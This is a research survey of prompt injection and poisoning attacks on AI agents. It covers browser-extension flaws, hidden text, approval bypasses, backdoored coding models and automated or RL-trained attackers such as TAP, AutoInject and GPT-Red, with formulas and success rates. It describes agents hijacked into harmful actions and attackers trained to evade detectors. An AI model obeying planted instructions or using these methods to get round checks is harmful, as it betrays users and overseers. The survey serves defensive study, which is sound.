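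The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts. This would help, but the OpenClaw attack shows how it can fail. If the first agent can send free text to the second, it can also forward the attacker's instructions. Limiting its messages to a fixed format, such as a choice between "approve" and "reject", would leave less room for that, though an attacker could still try to influence the choice.

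Instead of trying to steal a credential, an attacker could use a bug report to ask the agent for a patch that fixes the bug but also introduces a common security flaw. The project's tests could still pass, and a reviewer who saw that the bug was gone might not check the patch for other problems.

Harnesses can restrict where a coding agent connects, but these restrictions sometimes contain ordinary mistakes. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a long series of demonstrated attacks on AI tools, which Willison collected in *The Summer of Johann*. OpenAI's Codex offered a list of approved sites that included a domain where anyone could rent a server, so an attacker could use an approved address. In another demonstration, a planted prompt got the coding agent Amp to change its own configuration, which let the attacker run commands. Amp's developers fixed that flaw.

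An attacker can also compromise a coding agent before anyone installs it, by training its model on poisoned examples. In July, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, demonstrated this with an openly available model. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that after training on ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code that would let attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. A real attacker would still have to get people to use the poisoned model, which may be harder.

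In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss a more direct danger, in which poisoned datasets or saved copies of a model lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code itself. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) measured a version of this attack that starts with the web text used in pretraining. Zhang trained Qwen3 models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when a trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise.

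One part in a thousand is a lot of web text for an outsider to supply. Some attacks still worked at a share of only 0.0005%, but the abstract describes their success rate only as positive. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, but the success rate rose with model size, so commercial models may be more vulnerable.

### Forged clicks in browser agents

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude act in the browser, including in accounts the user is logged in to. In April 2026 the security company LayerX reported a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. The extension trusted any script running on Claude's website, and other extensions can put scripts there. LayerX showed that an extension with no permissions could run any prompt, skip the user's confirmation and take actions in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub.

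Anthropic released a fix on May 6 that added approval steps for privileged actions. CyberScoop reports that LayerX could still take over the agent in some scenarios by switching it to a privileged mode without the user's consent. Anthropic also restricted outside callers to nine prewritten tasks, so they could no longer supply their own prompts.

Manifold Security's July demonstration got past part of this restriction. The extension starts one of the nine tasks when it detects a click on a certain page element, but it doesn't check whether a person or a script made the click. Three of the tasks read the user's email, latest document and calendar. By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, but if "Act without asking" is switched on, the task runs at once. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version of the extension and confirmed the flaw, which Anthropic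 had not patched by July 14. The article describes a forged click starting a task, but doesn't describe stolen mail reaching an attacker.

LayerX described ClaudeBleed as a confused deputy, and that term fits both cases better than indirect prompt injection, which is how Manifold classified this attack. The extension treats a script's request as the user's. The attacker plants no text, because Anthropic wrote the prompt, and the flaw works the same way whichever Claude model the user selects. According to Manifold, one line of code that rejects scripted clicks would fix it. The bug is conventional, but the agent makes it more serious because a single click can start work across an account full of private data.

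Extensions threaten other browser agents as well. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes attacks that could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. Zenity instead planted prompts in places such as calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media reports results for five products.

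| Product | What Zenity got the agent to do |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | Take over a PC after reading a calendar invitation, and steal passwords from a 1Password account |
| OpenAI Atlas | Make private GitHub repositories public |
| Claude browser extension | Send phishing emails, and log in to accounts by reading one-time codes from the user's email |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | Visit a site that ran malware in the background |
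| Google Chrome with Gemini | Delete cloud servers on Amazon Web Services |

The same-origin policy in browsers has long kept one website from interfering with another. An agent weakens this protection without breaking the policy, because it can read instructions on one site and then act on another as the user. This is more plausibly a new problem than the forged click, since the browser can't stop the agent from moving between sites without making it much less useful.

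Google patched every flaw that Zenity reported to it, and Perplexity closed the route to the user's local files. The other companies said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, didn't consider them worth fixing or already knew about them. OpenAI had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and was already retiring it when Zenity presented the work.

The results don't clearly rank the products. Gulf News reports that the researchers found Atlas the best protected, while SC Media says only Chrome with Gemini did well. A list of successful attacks can support either view, depending on whether one gives more weight to the effort an attack took or the damage it did.

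### Content that only the agent sees

Checking a page or an email before giving it to an agent may not help if the agent reads something different from what was checked. ReversingLabs describes a Forcepoint experiment that used common HTML techniques to hide instructions in an email. The hidden text altered the AI's summary of the email, with no sign of tampering. Forcepoint tested a single summariser without safeguards, so the experiment shows that the attack can work, but not that it works on a particular commercial product.

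Images can hide text too. Software often shrinks a picture before a model reads it, and this can reveal words that a person wouldn't notice at full size. The security company Trail of Bits reports that attackers can exploit image scaling in Google Assistant, the Gemini command-line tool and several other products. Showing users the reduced image the model receives would let them see the hidden text, but only if they looked at the image.

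A website's owner can also send agents a different page from the one people see. The site must first recognise the agent, for example from the details its browser sends with each request. The user could then inspect every line of their page and find nothing wrong, because the hostile version went only to the agent.

### Approvals and late warnings

Many of these attacks would fail if a person refused the final action, so researchers have also looked for ways around approval, often ones in which the person is never asked. Trail of Bits bypassed the approval step for system commands on three agent platforms and ran its own code on each. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a 2025 attack on Manus, a general-purpose agent. A planted prompt could get the agent to open part of its machine to the internet, using a tool that did not require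 the user's approval.

An attacker may instead mislead the person who approves the agent's actions. LayerX manipulated what Claude perceived on the screen, and an agent that misreads a page could ask for approval of one action and carry out another. Exploits like this can show that a misleading request is possible, but measuring how often people would accept one requires an experiment with human participants.

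Salt Labs found that an agent's warning about a malicious prompt can come too late. Its researchers connected Manus to Gmail and sent an email with a hidden prompt, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus identified the prompt as malicious and told the user, but the researchers concluded that it had been trying to follow the email's instructions until a separate security mechanism stopped it. They began looking for a prompt that this mechanism wouldn't recognise in time.

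After trying other encodings, they disguised some simple JavaScript in an unusual form that uses very few different characters. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to display it, and in doing so ran it as code on a server. It warned the user only afterwards.

Salt Labs showed that email text could become a running program, but its test code was harmless, so the test didn't show how much an attacker could have stolen. The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty program, and the attack no longer works. Blocking one encoding would still leave attackers others to try. Encoded text that gets past the filter can do much less damage if the agent decodes text from strangers only where it has no credentials or network access.

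## Experiments with AI that rewrites an attack until it works

Salt Labs' researchers got past Manus's safeguards by trying one encoding after another by hand. An attacker model can automate this trial and error. Several teams have measured how much automated rewriting improves on a fixed attack, mostly in simulated environments.

### AgentDojo

Many of these experiments use the test bed from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024), which simulates four settings, namely a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office suite with email, a calendar and files. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing the two kinds gave 629 security cases in the first version. The attacker's text goes somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.

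After each run, ordinary code checks whether the attacker succeeded, for example whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Their own attacks, which used fixed wording, succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents of 2024.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

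Hofer and colleagues tested how far automated search can improve on fixed wording. They describe the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. For a single task, the attacker wants

`x_adv* = argmax P_θ( y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv) )`

Here `x_adv` is the text the attacker controls, and `x_fixed` is the rest of the context, including the system instructions, the user's request and the tool definitions. The function `C` inserts the attacker's text into that context, such as inside a calendar entry. `y*` is the output the attacker wants from the model, and `P_θ` is the probability that a model with weights `θ` generates it. "Argmax" selects the `x_adv` that makes this probability as high as possible, which is called `x_adv*`.

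An attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask needs one text that works in many situations:

`x_adv* = argmax Σ P_θ( y*(i) | C(x_fixed(i), x_adv) ), summed over i = 1 to k`

The attacker has `k` practice cases, and `(i)` marks the context and desired output of each one. The attacker's text has no index because it must be the same in every case. Since the formula adds up probabilities, a text that works fairly often in all of them can score higher than one that works perfectly in only a few. In practice, this "universal" text is a reusable opening and ending, and the attacker inserts a different goal between them each time.

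No one can test every possible text, so the attacker has to search.

### GCG and TAP

The first method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is a white-box attack. It starts with a plain statement of the attacker's goal and adds 15 tokens before it and 15 after. It then uses the model's weights to calculate a gradient, and from that estimates which token swaps would make the desired output more likely. At each of 800 steps, the software tests 256 swaps and keeps the best. The result is a readable request surrounded by gibberish.

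GCG needs an exact output to aim for. Instead of the tool call itself, Hofer and colleagues used a sentence in which the agent agrees to the request, because a tool call has a strict format that is easy to get slightly wrong. In a small comparison, the attack succeeded about 13% of the time when aiming for agreement, compared with about 5% when aiming for the tool call.

The second method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), needs no access to the target model's weights. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues developed it to jailbreak chatbots in *Tree of Attacks* (2023). An attacker model writes several variants of a prompt, a judge model scores them, and only the best continue to the next round. With just one variant per round, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the search needed nearly twice as many queries.

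Take Hofer and colleagues' example of the calendar entry that gets an agent to send an email. With their settings, a first round of TAP works as follows:

1. The attacker model, GPT-5, receives the attacker's goal, the conversation so far and a list of persuasion tactics. It writes three candidate texts on each of three branches, or nine in all.
2. The software puts each candidate into the calendar entry and runs the target agent.
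3. The judge, GPT-5-mini, compares the agent's reply and tool calls with the attacker's goal and gives a score from 1 to 10. Ignoring the text earns a 1 or 2, while a clear promise to send the email can earn a 9.
4. The software keeps the eight best candidates.
5. The attacker model receives each one's score, along with the agent's reply and tool calls, and writes new versions.

The search ends when a candidate scores high enough or after five rounds. In this example, the winning text imitated an urgent order from an administrator to abandon the calendar lookup and send the email.

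The judge rewards partial progress to give the attacker model something to build on, but this also leads it to label some failed attacks as successes. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the judge recognised every real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it predicted were real. A search can therefore stop at a text that doesn't work, and a better judge might make TAP more effective than these results suggest.

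### Small open models and GPT-5

Hofer and colleagues combined five user tasks with four injection tasks in each AgentDojo setting, for 80 task pairs in total. They attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and GPT-5, a frontier model at the time. They ran every search four times and delivered each resulting text six times. They did not test TAP on Gemma3-4B because they found no software that could serve the model with tool calls.

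| Attack | Qwen3-4B: success per delivery | GPT-5: success per delivery | GPT-5: task pairs broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, single task | 23.0% | Under 1% | – |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Under 1% | – |
| TAP, single task | 44.6% | 4.5% | About 14% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 30% |

The 30% comes from four searches and almost certainly also counts the six repeats of each text, because four deliveries that each succeed 4.7% of the time would break at most 18.8% of the pairs on average. An attacker might therefore need up to 24 deliveries per task to match it.

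TAP did better than GCG even on Qwen3-4B, where GCG could use the model's weights. The gradients GCG computed from those weights seem to have helped little. In a test on two of the settings, a version of GCG that proposed random token swaps succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the standard version. TAP can change the whole pretext of an attack, which GCG can't easily do by swapping one token at a time.

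Different pretexts worked on different models. Qwen3-4B often obeyed fake overrides attributed to someone in authority, but GPT-5 tended to ignore them and continue with the user's task. The texts that worked on GPT-5 looked like part of that task. One was a bill containing the attacker's payment details, and another claimed that the calendar would be locked until the agent deleted a certain file. GPT-5 remarked that the account number on the bill looked wrong and asked for confirmation, but still included it in its plan.

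GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details before acting, which stopped the attack. The universal attack on GPT-5 failed completely on travel tasks, the one setting Hofer and colleagues had left out of its practice cases. Against Qwen3-4B, the universal attack worked almost as well on travel tasks as elsewhere.

### Stronger attackers, refusals and transfer

A stronger attacker model raised success rates, especially for universal attacks. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-mini as the attacker, universal TAP's success rate rose from 10.7% to 45.2% on Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 4.7% on GPT-5. Single-task attacks on Qwen3-4B improved less, from 36.6% to 44.6%. Finding one text that works in many situations is harder, so a more capable model helps more. Better models will make better attackers unless their developers can stop them from helping with attacks.

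Safety training made GPT-5-mini less reliable as an attacker. The model sometimes refused to write an injection, and sometimes wrote one that warned the target about the attack. At first, about 47% of its searches ended with an empty text or a refusal. Hofer and colleagues then described the work as a defensive security test and had the judge penalise refusals, which reduced the share to about 23%. This workaround was fairly simple, and an attacker could also use an open model with its safety training removed.

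Attacks optimised on a small open model mostly failed on commercial models. GCG texts optimised on Qwen3-4B worked 24.7–36.0% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test covered only GCG, whose gibberish exploits quirks of one model family. TAP's readable pretexts might transfer better.

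### IterInject and the diagnosis of failures

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker model a diagnosis of each attempt instead of a score like the one from TAP's judge. Ordinary code checks the agent's tool calls and looks for words such as "malicious" or "sorry" in its reply, then labels the result as a success, a partial success, detected or ignored. The attacker model gets the label, an explanation and a history of earlier attempts. If the agent detected the attack, the advice is to disguise it better, and if the agent ignored it, to make it more persuasive.

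Chen and colleagues compared IterInject with AgentDojo's fixed prompts and with AgentVigil, an earlier search method that rewrites texts without a detailed diagnosis. The table gives success rates across 510 AgentDojo cases.

| Target model | Fixed prompts | AgentVigil | IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 39.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 29.0% | 32.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 23.1% | 26.5% |
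| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 18.2% | 17.5% |

Across the four models, IterInject succeeded 633 times, but only 190 of those successes came from rewriting an attack after the first attempt failed. IterInject's gains over fixed prompts were much larger on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark, where fixed prompts succeeded in under 4% of cases and IterInject in 33–90%. On InjecAgent, AgentVigil did about as well as IterInject against two of the four models.

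IterInject starts from a set of disguises, many of them taken from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. On InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wants a directly harmful action, attacks on Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 24.2% of the time with disguises alone, 18.3% with rewriting alone, and 66.7% with both. Rewriting seems to work best when the first draft is already good. None of the tests kept the rewriting but removed the diagnosis, so they don't show how much the diagnosis adds.

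Chen and colleagues also attacked Claude Code and achieved five of nine goals, including reading a sensitive file and making a network request. They ran it on MiniMax-M2.1, another company's model, so the result is weak evidence about Claude Code with a Claude model. They counted a goal as achieved if any of 39 disguises worked, with up to ten attempts each. One of the five goals was only to repeat a phrase. Excluding it, 13 of the 312 combinations of disguise and goal succeeded, or about 4%. They did not fully achieve any of the three goals that involved writing or changing files.

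### Reusing what worked

TAP starts from scratch on each new task. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, which instead keeps a library of tactics. After a round of attacks, a model writes up each tactic that worked, noting which targets it suits and when it fails. For each new case, the attacker model receives up to three relevant entries and has ten attempts.

Wang and colleagues built the library by attacking four GPT and Claude models, then tried it on others. In 30 AgentDojo cases, PIMiner succeeded 86.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 3.3% against Claude Opus 4.5. The last figure is a single success, so it shows strong resistance to this attacker but doesn't measure the rate precisely. The library also helped other attacker models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker and GPT-4o-mini as the target, a simpler search called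 PAIR succeeded 14% of the time without the library and 52% with it. Tactics described in plain language can evidently transfer between models, while GCG's tokens mostly can't.

*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVOR, a method that learns tactics from practice runs and then writes one text for each new case, with no feedback from the target and no second attempt. The researchers tested it on OpenClaw-IPI, a benchmark they built in which the agent's tools really run. SAVOR succeeded in 49.2% of cases against GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 38.3% for a fixed template. There were only 60 test cases, each tried under two simple defences, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

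### The cost of one successful attack

One way to measure an attack method's efficiency is to divide the number of times the target agent ran by the number of successful attacks. The figures below are calculated from the papers' query budgets and success rates. They come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank all the methods.

| Method | Target model | Benchmark | Agent runs per success |
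|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | GPT-5.4-mini | Agent Security Bench | 2.1 |
| IterInject, as re-run by Hou and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Agent Security Bench | 10.2 |
| SAVOR, including practice | GPT-5.4-mini | Agent Security Bench | 15.9 |
| IterInject | Qwen3.5-27B | InjecAgent | About 4–6 |
| PIMiner, excluding practice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | AgentDojo | 3–12 |
| PIMiner, excluding practice | GPT-5.1 | AgentDojo | 10–19 |
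| PIMiner, excluding practice | Claude Opus 4.5 | AgentDojo | 291–300 |

The PIMiner figures are ranges because Wang and colleagues report a limit of ten attempts per case, not the exact number used. The IterInject figure on InjecAgent is a range because its reported average may or may not include the first attempt. For SAVOR, Hou and colleagues count 1,600 practice runs and 200 test runs under each defence, but leave out the runs they used to choose between tactics. Their version of IterInject appears to have filled in templates without using a model to write the text, so their results for it may understate the original method.

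The fixed template needed the fewest runs per success on Agent Security Bench because it worked 47% of the time without any rewriting. That benchmark also makes attacks easier than they should be, since it forces the attacker's tool into every stage of the agent's work. Some runs matter more to an attacker than others, because a failed attack on the victim may give the attacker away, while practice on the attacker's own copy of an agent is private. SAVOR sends each victim one text, while IterInject sends five in this comparison.

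Hofer and colleagues don't report how many queries each success took. Under their settings, a full single-task TAP search could test about 105 texts, but on Qwen3-4B the first or second text often worked. A single-task search took about 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 hours with GCG. At the success rates on Qwen3-4B, an attacker who sends each text once would need about 1.3 hours of searching per success with TAP and 6.5 hours with GCG. Universal searches took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 hours with GCG, but an attacker can reuse the result.

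Wang and colleagues estimate that building PIMiner's library cost about $147, including about $20 for queries to the target models. SAVOR's final writing step cost less than a hundredth of a cent per text. At these prices, an attacker's main obstacle is more likely to be getting access to a realistic copy of the target than paying for the search.

### What the experiments give the attacker

TAP and IterInject improve an attack text by testing it repeatedly on the target agent. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may get only one attempt. If the assistant is a commercial product, however, the attacker can open an account and practise there first. The code of many coding agents is also public, so an attacker can practise on a copy. A company's private agent, with its own instructions and tools, would be much harder to copy.

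Attackers can use the same approach for other kinds of text. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), an attacker model refines false memories using its own stand-in queries. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) starts a similar search from model-written tool descriptions. The search in *AutoDojo* (2026) runs directly against a defended agent, so the text adapts to the defence even if the attacker doesn't know which defence is in use.

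The experiments also assume a well-informed attacker. Hofer and colleagues give the attacker the agent's tool definitions and prompt format and, in single-task attacks, the user's exact request. Chen and colleagues say their attacker can't see the system prompt, but they wrote 12 of their 39 disguises for Claude Code after reverse-engineering its system prompt and message formats. This knowledge may not always matter much, since Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that information about the user or system helped fixed attacks only slightly. But the best texts against GPT-5 imitated the documents its task called for, which is hard to do without some idea of the task.

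Attackers in experiments can also get more feedback than real ones. TAP's attacker model receives the target's full reply and tool calls, so it can distinguish an agent that noticed the attack from one that never considered it. A real attacker who tries to make an agent send them an email will know if it arrives, but if it doesn't, they won't know whether the model refused, a filter blocked the message or the user never opened the assistant. During testing, PIMiner gets only the agent's final output and whether the attack succeeded, which is closer to what a real attacker might have.

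Finally, AgentDojo puts the attacker's text where the agent is expected to read it while doing the user's task, so it mostly measures what Day and colleagues call compliance and leaves out much of what they call reachability. In the Claude Code test, Chen and colleagues also approved every tool call automatically, so no one had a chance to refuse the network request.

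## Experiments with AI trained to attack agents

TAP and IterInject use an attacker model without training it further. Running a thousand searches does not make GPT-5 better at writing injections, and PIMiner's library only gives the model notes to read. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights, so skill gained on practice cases can carry over to new ones.

### How the training works

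Suppose an attacker again wants a calendar entry that gets an agent to send an email. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The attacker model receives the goal and writes a group of different injections, often 8 or 16.
2. The software puts each injection into the calendar entry and runs the target agent.
3. A checker, usually ordinary code, looks for the forbidden tool call with the right address. It gives a reward of 1 if it finds the call and 0 if it doesn't.
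4. The software adjusts the attacker model's weights so that the successful injections become more likely and the failed ones less likely.

After many rounds, the model favours styles that work on this target. Nobody has to know in advance what those styles are.

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers also use to train models in mathematics. It compares each injection with the others in its group:

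`advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation`

The advantage determines how strongly an injection affects the weights, and a successful injection gets a larger advantage when successes are rare. If one injection in a group of 16 succeeds, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If eight succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure −1.

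### Why rare success stalls the training

When all 16 injections fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. Against a target that resists 99.9% of attempts, this is the normal result:

`(1 − 0.001)^16 ≈ 0.984`

About 98% of groups contain no success. At a success rate of 1% the share is 85%, and at 10% it is 19%.

These group sizes are realistic. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes an attacker trained with 16 tries per group and about 19,200 tries per target, or 1,200 groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about 19 of those groups would contain a successful try to learn from.

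Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, but stayed near zero against commercial models and models with built-in defences. An attacker can't make the target easier, as a trainer in mathematics can by starting with easier problems, so researchers have looked for other ways to give the attacker model something to learn from.

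### RL-Hammer and the easier target

Wen and colleagues' method, RL-Hammer, adds a second target that is easier to fool and trains the attacker model on both targets at once. An injection earns the full reward if it fools both models and part of it if it fools one. The attacker succeeds against the easy model from early on, and some of the tactics that work on it also work on the hard one. Training on the easy model first and the hard one afterwards didn't work, because the attacker had already settled on tricks that only fooled the easy one.

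Wen and colleagues also removed GRPO's usual penalty for drifting far from the model's original behaviour. That penalty preserves general abilities, which a specialised attacker doesn't need.

The attacker model was itself a copy of Llama-3.1-8B. On 100 test cases from InjecAgent, it succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 3% for the best fixed prompt and 0% for an attacker trained only on the easy model. Against GPT-5, an attacker trained on both GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini succeeded 72% of the time.

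InjecAgent is an easy test because the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even when the researchers gave the agents the attacker's tasks as ordinary user requests, GPT-4o completed only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, so many of the failed attacks had little to do with resistance to prompt injection.

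The trained attackers specialized in the models they were trained on. No attacker trained on other models succeeded more than 1% of the time against GPT-5, not even the one trained only on GPT-5-mini. A full training run at Wen and colleagues' settings sends each target model about 99,000 injections, and they note that a provider might detect this and ban the account.

An attacker can also add other aims to the reward. A language model acting as a detector flagged 85% of RL-Hammer's injections. After RL-Hammer trained further with a reward for avoiding that detector, the detector flagged none of its injections, and the attack still worked 97% of the time.

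### AutoInject and the best attempt so far

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, found a way to learn from failures. Their method, AutoInject, keeps the best injection found so far and has a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each new one is more likely to succeed. The judge's estimated probability becomes part of the reward:

`reward = α × (attack succeeded) + β × (user's task completed) + γ × (probability of beating the best so far)`

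The weights α, β and γ set how much each part of the reward counts. Sixteen failed injections can now receive 16 different rewards, so the attacker can learn from the group even if nothing has worked yet. The judge can be wrong about what will work on the target, so γ changes during training to keep the judge's scores from outweighing real successes.

The comparison helps most when successful attacks are rare. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, AutoInject succeeded on 36.6% of task pairs against GPT-5-nano. Its success rate was 25.0% without the comparison and 17.4% with neither the comparison nor the training. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, it succeeded on 97.7% with the comparison and 95.1% without it.

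AutoInject's attacker model has only 1.5 billion parameters. On the full benchmark, it broke 58.0% of task pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best fixed prompts. However, AutoInject had up to 260 tries at each pair, a large advantage over a fixed prompt. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly rewrites its best injections, is a fairer comparison because it had the same number of tries. It did almost as well as AutoInject on the small model Qwen3-4B (40.0% versus 42.5%) but much worse on the banking tasks with GPT-5-nano (13.9% versus 36.6%).

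Chen, Zhang and Tramèr also report that AutoInject beat TAP on Qwen3-4B, but the TAP result they used came from Hofer and colleagues, with GPT-5-mini as the attacker model. With GPT-5 as the attacker model, TAP did slightly better than AutoInject. A very small trained model can therefore roughly match a frontier model that only searches for attacks, at least against an easy target.

AutoInject's reward favours injections that leave the user's task intact. As a result, GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of users' tasks under its attacks, compared with 80.4% without an attack. This makes the attacks harder to notice, because a user whose task was completed has little reason to read the log. A real attacker usually can't see whether a stranger's task succeeded, so this kind of training is more practical on the attacker's own copy of the agent.

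### PISmith and the loss of variety

Even when a few injections succeed, the attacker model can overfit to them. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO reinforces the exact wording of the first few successes, so the injections in the next group are more alike and less likely to contain a new idea. Over successive rounds, the model comes to write nearly the same text every time. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes the same tendency in plain GRPO.

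Yin and colleagues' method, also called PISmith, makes two changes. The first is a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choice of words is. The bonus grows when successes are rare, but it applies only when entropy falls below a set level, because a constant bonus would push the model into writing nonsense. The second change multiplies the advantage of each success. With a maximum of 5, the formula is

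`multiplier = 1 + (5 − 1) × (τ − success rate) / τ`

whenever the group's success rate is below a threshold τ. A success in a group at half the threshold counts three times as much as it otherwise would.

The researchers tested PISmith on Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to ignore injected instructions. Across 13 benchmarks, a single PISmith injection succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for plain GRPO. PISmith's rate fell to 9% without the entropy bonus and to 57% without the multiplier. Giving successes extra weight evidently helps little if the attack model has stopped finding new ones.

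Those benchmarks involve answering questions and summarising documents, so they aren't tests of agents. On InjecAgent, PISmith and RL-Hammer had similar success rates against the same model, 99% and 98%. On AgentDojo, PISmith's single attempts succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-nano. The rate against GPT-5-nano rose to 52% when the researchers trained the attacker on a wider range of tasks, so the lower rate was partly due to narrow training.

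Rewarding variety directly can lead an attack model to make only superficial changes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded RL-Hammer for injections that differed from one another, the model improved its variety score by changing capital letters or putting an irrelevant question in front of the same injection, without changing its strategy.

PISmith's multiplier also has no effect on a group with no successes, because multiplying zero by five still gives zero. According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), PISmith has this problem when it starts training against a robust frontier model. The paper proposes a curriculum of increasing difficulty instead. *CoER* (2026) first trains the attacker model to imitate successful attacks written by two larger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0, before it learns from its own attempts.

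### The attacker OpenAI built for Atlas

OpenAI has also been training attackers for some time. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes what its authors believed was the first automated method for finding indirect prompt injections. Attackers have so many different goals that no single checker could recognise them all, so the method generates its rewards automatically.

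A year later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attacker that targeted the company's Atlas browser agent. The attacker was a frontier model trained with reinforcement learning. While working on an injection, it could send a draft to a simulator, which showed how the browser agent would react, including the agent's private reasoning. It then revised the draft and tried again before submitting a final version.

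In one example from OpenAI, the AI attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says the attacker could steer agents through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies human testers had not. OpenAI's post gives no success rates, so it is best read as a demonstration.

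### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this approach with a form of self-play in which the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026). The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at that point.

Each round begins with an ordinary agent task, such as searching the web or fixing code. The software chooses where to place the attack, such as in a search result or the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the agent to send out a secret key. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at that location. It can test a limited number of drafts on the defending model, and often sees the model's full response and the probabilities of its words.

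Once GPT-Red submits the final version of its attack, automated checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider couldn't reach. Otherwise, the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for completing the user's task. Both models learn from the result.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones. Early in training it wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it planted text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own. OpenAI calls this a fake chain of thought.

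Wallace and colleagues saw the same loss of variety as Yin and colleagues. An attacker facing only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they used many defenders. In a test with nine, attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the others, so the attacker had to look for each one's weakness.

GPT-Red can also write code to speed up its search. In one exercise, the defender had to pick out the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a script that tried five versions of a misleading message five times each. Four versions fooled the defender every time, and GPT-Red submitted one of those.

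### GPT-Red against human attackers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an internal replica of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacking model found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

Training explains only part of that gap. Wallace and colleagues also tested an ordinary GPT-5.5 that had not been trained to attack anything. It did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could test and revise its drafts. GPT-Red did better still, and used the testing tool more. An attacker who can't train a model can therefore still gain a lot by letting a good one test and revise its attacks on the target.

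Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything. In the replica, GPT-Red had a fixed list of scenarios, while a person might think of a kind of attack that isn't on the list.

### A vending machine and a coding agent

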